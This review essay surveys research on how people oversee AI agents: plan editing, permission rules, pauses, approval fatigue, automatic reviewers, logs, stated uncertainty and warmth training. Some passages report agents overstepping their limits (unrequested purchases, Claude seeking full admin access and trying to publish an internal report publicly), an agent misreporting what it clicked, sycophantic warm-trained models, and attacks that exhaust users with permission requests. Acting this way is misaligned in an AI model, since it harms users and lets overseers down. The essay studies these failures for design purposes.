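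Letting people edit the plans did not improve their calibration on any task, and made it worse for the alarms. Editing raised the success rate for the currency exchanges from zero to between 10% and 13%, but people also damaged good plans. The agent set the alarms correctly for 75% to 82% of those who could edit, compared with 89% to 95% of those who couldn't. Supervising the agent's actions was more useful, mainly for the trip to Japan, where it raised the success rate from 3–6% to 22–23%. Editing and supervising both took more mental effort and lowered people's confidence, and neither reliably raised the average success rate across all six tasks.

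People were better at judging results than plans. In the fully automatic group, 11% distrusted the currency plan, but 48% distrusted its result. About half were still satisfied, even though the job was missing an exchange. As a remedy, He and colleagues propose a trial run in which the agent simulates the whole task, so that the user can see the outcome and decide whether to change anything before it happens.

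The agent's model is old, and the fault in the currency plan broke a rule that participants had learned only in a tutorial. People may do better with plans for work they know. Programmers who use Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some of those rejections will be because programmers changed their minds, not because they found a fault, but the rejections suggest that programmers read the plans.

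#### Rules that put off the decision

A user can also set permissions in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in software. The participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed to do what the user had asked, and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

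One group approved or refused every action. A second decided only on the actions that an automatic reviewer passed to them. A third began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The group with rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, 40%, compared with 60% for the group that decided on every action and 54% for the group with the reviewer.

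Most of the rules only postponed the decision, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they wrote. They then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions that the agent asked about. Rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but writing them took up most of the time saved.

People with rules may have approved so much because they felt they had already dealt with the risk, but the reason is unclear. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group alone, so assignment to the groups was not fully random. And some of the unrequested actions may have been welcome, since 88% of the people who decided everything themselves let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight.

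These categories were also very broad. A rule about spending money covers both the taxi the user asked for and the lounge pass she didn't ask for. A permission for a single task could be narrower, such as allowing the agent to pay up to $40 for one taxi and nothing else.

That would suit how programmers already decide. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 81% were more likely to grant access with clear limits, and 67% were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. Most also had some fixed limits, and 62% said they would never give an agent sensitive data. But somebody has to write narrow permissions, and the agent will get stuck if that person forgets something it needs.

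### During the task: reports and pauses

Many agents display a running list of their actions so that the user can step in. The list is useful only if it is accurate and the user is watching it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use three agents and found that the most common error was a mismatch between the listed action and the real one. An agent planning a trip reported that it had clicked on July 4th, but its screenshot showed July 9th. Six of the eight people also said that being able to take over at any moment left them unsure when to look.

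An agent can solve the second problem by pausing at chosen points. Zhou and colleagues treat the choice of points as a way to save time. When people found a mistake at the end of a task, they usually went back to the beginning, inspected each step until they found the first error, explained how to fix it and waited while the agent redid the rest. For a stretch of n steps that ends in a check, the expected time this adds is roughly

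check + Σ P(first error at step m) × (inspect steps 1 to m + correct + redo steps m to n)

where the sum runs over every step in the stretch. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. A check takes 5 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 and redoing a step takes 10. Leaving out the time to explain the correction, and counting only the first mistake in each stretch, a single check at the end adds about 111 seconds. Checking after every step adds 115 seconds, almost all of it spent on steps that were fine. Checking after every five steps adds only 61.

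The full model lets each step have its own error rate and works backwards from the end of the task to find the best places to pause. In an experiment with 48 people and simulated agents that made mistakes, pausing at these points cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the pauses.

This model assumes that the user will recognise a mistake and that the agent can redo the work. Neither assumption holds for an email to a professor, and nobody can redo the first impression it makes. An agent should therefore pause immediately before any action that is irreversible or visible to other people, even if the time-saving schedule would put the check elsewhere. The students who felt delegation regret wanted a chance to stop at the same point.

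An assistant that pauses before acting can ask the user for more than a yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of pause in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, one for simple approval and one that hands control to a person, who can change the details before the action goes ahead. *Morae* (2025) describes an agent that checks at each step whether the user has a choice to make. By contrast, when OpenAI's Operator was told to add the cheapest sweetened sparkling water to a cart, it did so without offering the user a choice. Pausing to offer one would annoy someone who wanted only the cheapest, so the agent still needs something like Horvitz's rule for when to ask.

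#### When approval becomes a habit

Pauses for approval stop working if there are too many. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably safe.

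In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than most programmers because they weren't working on their own projects, and those who got through 50 requests may have differed from the rest. But permission requests that fail to stop most clearly dangerous commands are a weak safeguard, even if real users are several times more careful.

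Some approval prompts don't give even a careful reader enough information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains.

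Anthropic now has a second program review each action by default, and asks the user for permission less often. This reviewer blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while they rejected only 6 that it had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only to about 90%. In exchange, users give up some control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only two options, constant prompts or an automatic reviewer that users can hardly influence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. The reviewer's value depends on how much safe work it stops as well as how many dangerous commands it catches, since a reviewer that blocked everything would catch them all.

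Attackers may also learn to exploit tired users. Google DeepMind expects attacks that wear people down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

Users are likely to pay more attention to permission requests if assistants make fewer of them and keep them for actions that matter. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34% of respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, but 77% still looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges. Salerno and colleagues also warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired. Refusals can also be ambiguous. A student who refuses to let an agent email her professor may dislike the draft, or may not want the professor contacted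 at all. If the agent can't distinguish these reasons, it may send the same question through the course website.

### After the task: logs, undo and track records

A log lets the user find out what the agent did. Of the programmers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 74% already read through the agent's changes and 67% check its logs or reasoning, but 63% sometimes doubt that an agent is doing what it claims. A log that the surrounding software compiles from the agent's actions would deserve more trust than the agent's own account, given the confusion over July 4th. Logs also grow quickly, and one interviewee said it was impossible to perceive what an agent's helper agents were really doing.

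Undo reduces the loss from a mistake. Under the decision rule for delegation, this makes it reasonable to hand tasks to a less reliable agent without trusting it more. One programmer in the interviews relied on backups and on Git, a system that keeps earlier versions of files. Designers can extend the idea to some actions that seem final, for instance by holding an email for ten minutes before sending it. But undo protects only people who notice the mistake in time, and half of those with a missing currency exchange did not notice it. Designers should also show whether an action can be undone before it is taken, as Salerno and colleagues recommend.

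A track record can help with the next decision, if it is specific to the task. Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, sorts requests into 30 types using a large set of comparisons in which people chose the better of two models' answers. For each model and type, Gu calculates

win rate = comparisons the model won ÷ comparisons it took part in

and, for each type, the share of comparisons that ended in a tie. The system shows the user which type it thinks her request belongs to and lets her correct it. It then picks the model with the best win rate for that type. If ties are common, it treats the task as risky and takes extra care, for example by asking a question or having a second model check the work. Afterwards it records what it chose and why.

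Knowing the type of request improved predictions of which model people would prefer, so a separate record for each type is informative. Gu has not tested whether seeing these records helps users. A win rate also measures popularity rather than correctness. A model that flatters people might earn an excellent record for relationship advice, and two models that are equally wrong could tie. For the café owner, who wants correct orders, "18 of your last 20 orders were correct" would be a better record, although it takes twenty orders to build.

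### Explanations and stated uncertainty

An assistant can help its user judge how far to trust an answer by giving reasons or admitting doubt. Giving reasons has mostly worked less well than researchers hoped. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which explanations made 308 people rely more on a language model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

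A language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer almost as easily as for a right one, so fluency is weak evidence that the answer is right. Readers can check an answer against a source, and they can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject. Designers could therefore put more effort into linking to sources and less into persuasive prose, though sources help only readers who open them.

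People rely less on an assistant that admits doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a language model. When the model expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less and got more answers right. But a model that added "I'm not sure" to every answer would also lower trust in its correct answers.

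Accurate estimates of uncertainty can make an assistant more valuable even if its work gets no better. Suppose the café owner's agent is right about 90% of orders for perishable goods. Delegating them unchecked is too risky, so she writes them all herself, and each is worth $3.60. Now suppose the agent also gives its chance of being right, which is 98% for half the orders and 82% for the rest. Each order in the better half is worth 19.6 − 4 − 3 = $12.60 if she delegates it. She still writes the others, and her average rises to $8.10 per order, almost as much as the $8.40 she would get by checking every order. If the percentages are wrong, she will send out bad orders with more confidence than before.

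### Direct control or agents

Designers also have to decide what kind of thing an assistant should appear to be. Ben Shneiderman, who introduced the term "direct manipulation", debated this with Pattie Maes at two conferences in 1997, and they published the exchange as *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*. Shneiderman argued that people want to feel in control of a computer and responsible for what they do with it, so designers should give them predictable displays that respond at once and let them reverse their actions. Someone choosing a film could move sliders for its length and year and watch the matching titles change, without needing software to guess their taste.

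Maes replied that people had more to deal with than they could handle by hand. Information changed constantly, many users had no training, and nobody could watch a slider all day in case something new appeared. She saw agents as an addition to direct manipulation rather than a replacement, and agreed that users need to understand and control agents. She added that an agent did not need a face or a personality.

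The two were closer than the title suggests, and later developments have supported both. People now delegate work that no set of sliders could handle, as Maes expected. But the plan editors, pause buttons and undo commands that make agents safer are forms of direct manipulation. Zhou and colleagues point out that the spread of agents has revived the argument over how much they should do on their own.

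A newer dispute is about how human an assistant should seem. In *On AI Anthropomorphism* (2023), Shneiderman debated Michael Muller and objected to chatbots that call themselves "I", because this can mislead people about what the system is and who is responsible for it. Muller was more open to designs between a tool and a person. Conversation is an easy way to explain a complicated request, and removing every humanlike feature from it would be awkward.

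The evidence gives designers little reason to make assistants seem more human, since neither presenting language models as companions nor making a friendly chatbot friendlier did much to raise trust. A human manner also suggests human abilities that an assistant may lack. For example, a person who apologises warmly for a mistake usually remembers not to repeat it, but an assistant may have no memory of the conversation the next day.

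#### Training for warmth

Warmth can also make an assistant less accurate. In *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to give warmer replies. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They gave more wrong facts and bad medical advice, and supported conspiracy theories more often. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user said they were sad.

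The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of ability, so a company that ran only those tests could miss the problem. The problem may arise because people often soften the truth to be kind, and a model that learns to sound like them also learns to do this. This resembles the finding that models trained to write insecure code became malicious in other ways.

The experiment does not show that warm assistants must be inaccurate, because the researchers changed the models' tone without rewarding them for staying correct. A developer could train for both warmth and accuracy, just as friends and good doctors can be kind while delivering bad news. But a developer who adjusts an assistant's manner should retest its accuracy, including with users who are upset or mistaken.

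### What developers ask of their assistants

Some developers publish long documents that set out the character and behavior they want their models to have, such as Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). The two companies agree on much of what matters for trust.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Serve the request and the goal behind it, reading it neither too literally nor too freely | Follow instructions in the light of what the user intends |
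| Candour | Tell no lies, not even white lies, and volunteer what the person would want to know | Don't mislead or flatter the user |
| Autonomy | Raise concerns, then respect people's decisions about their own lives | Pursue no agenda; raise concerns, then respect the user's decision |
| Dependence | Accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection | Support people's ties to others and avoid encouraging emotional reliance |

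OpenAI treats honesty towards the user as a default the user can explicitly change, while Anthropic wants Claude to be honest almost without exception. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic doesn't count playing a role at the user's request as lying. OpenAI gives more detailed instructions for agents. It says agents should act within a scope agreed with the user, including which side effects are acceptable and when to stop for approval.

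Anthropic's test for dependence is sensible but hard to apply. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and there is nothing wrong with relying on Claude for that. A trainee programmer who makes the same request might regret it when she has to find an error alone. The two requests can be identically worded, so the assistant would have to ask or know something about the person to tell them apart.

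Models do not always follow the rules their developers publish. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' published rules and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. Language models judged the answers, so some of the violations may be the judges' errors, and the tested models are no longer current. Newer agents have similar lapses, such as acting without asking when a simulated user wanted to review the action first.

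Anthropic describes three lapses within the company, two of which involved access and publishing. In one, an employee asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account. In the other, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public website. The automatic reviewer, a separate program, stopped both attempts.
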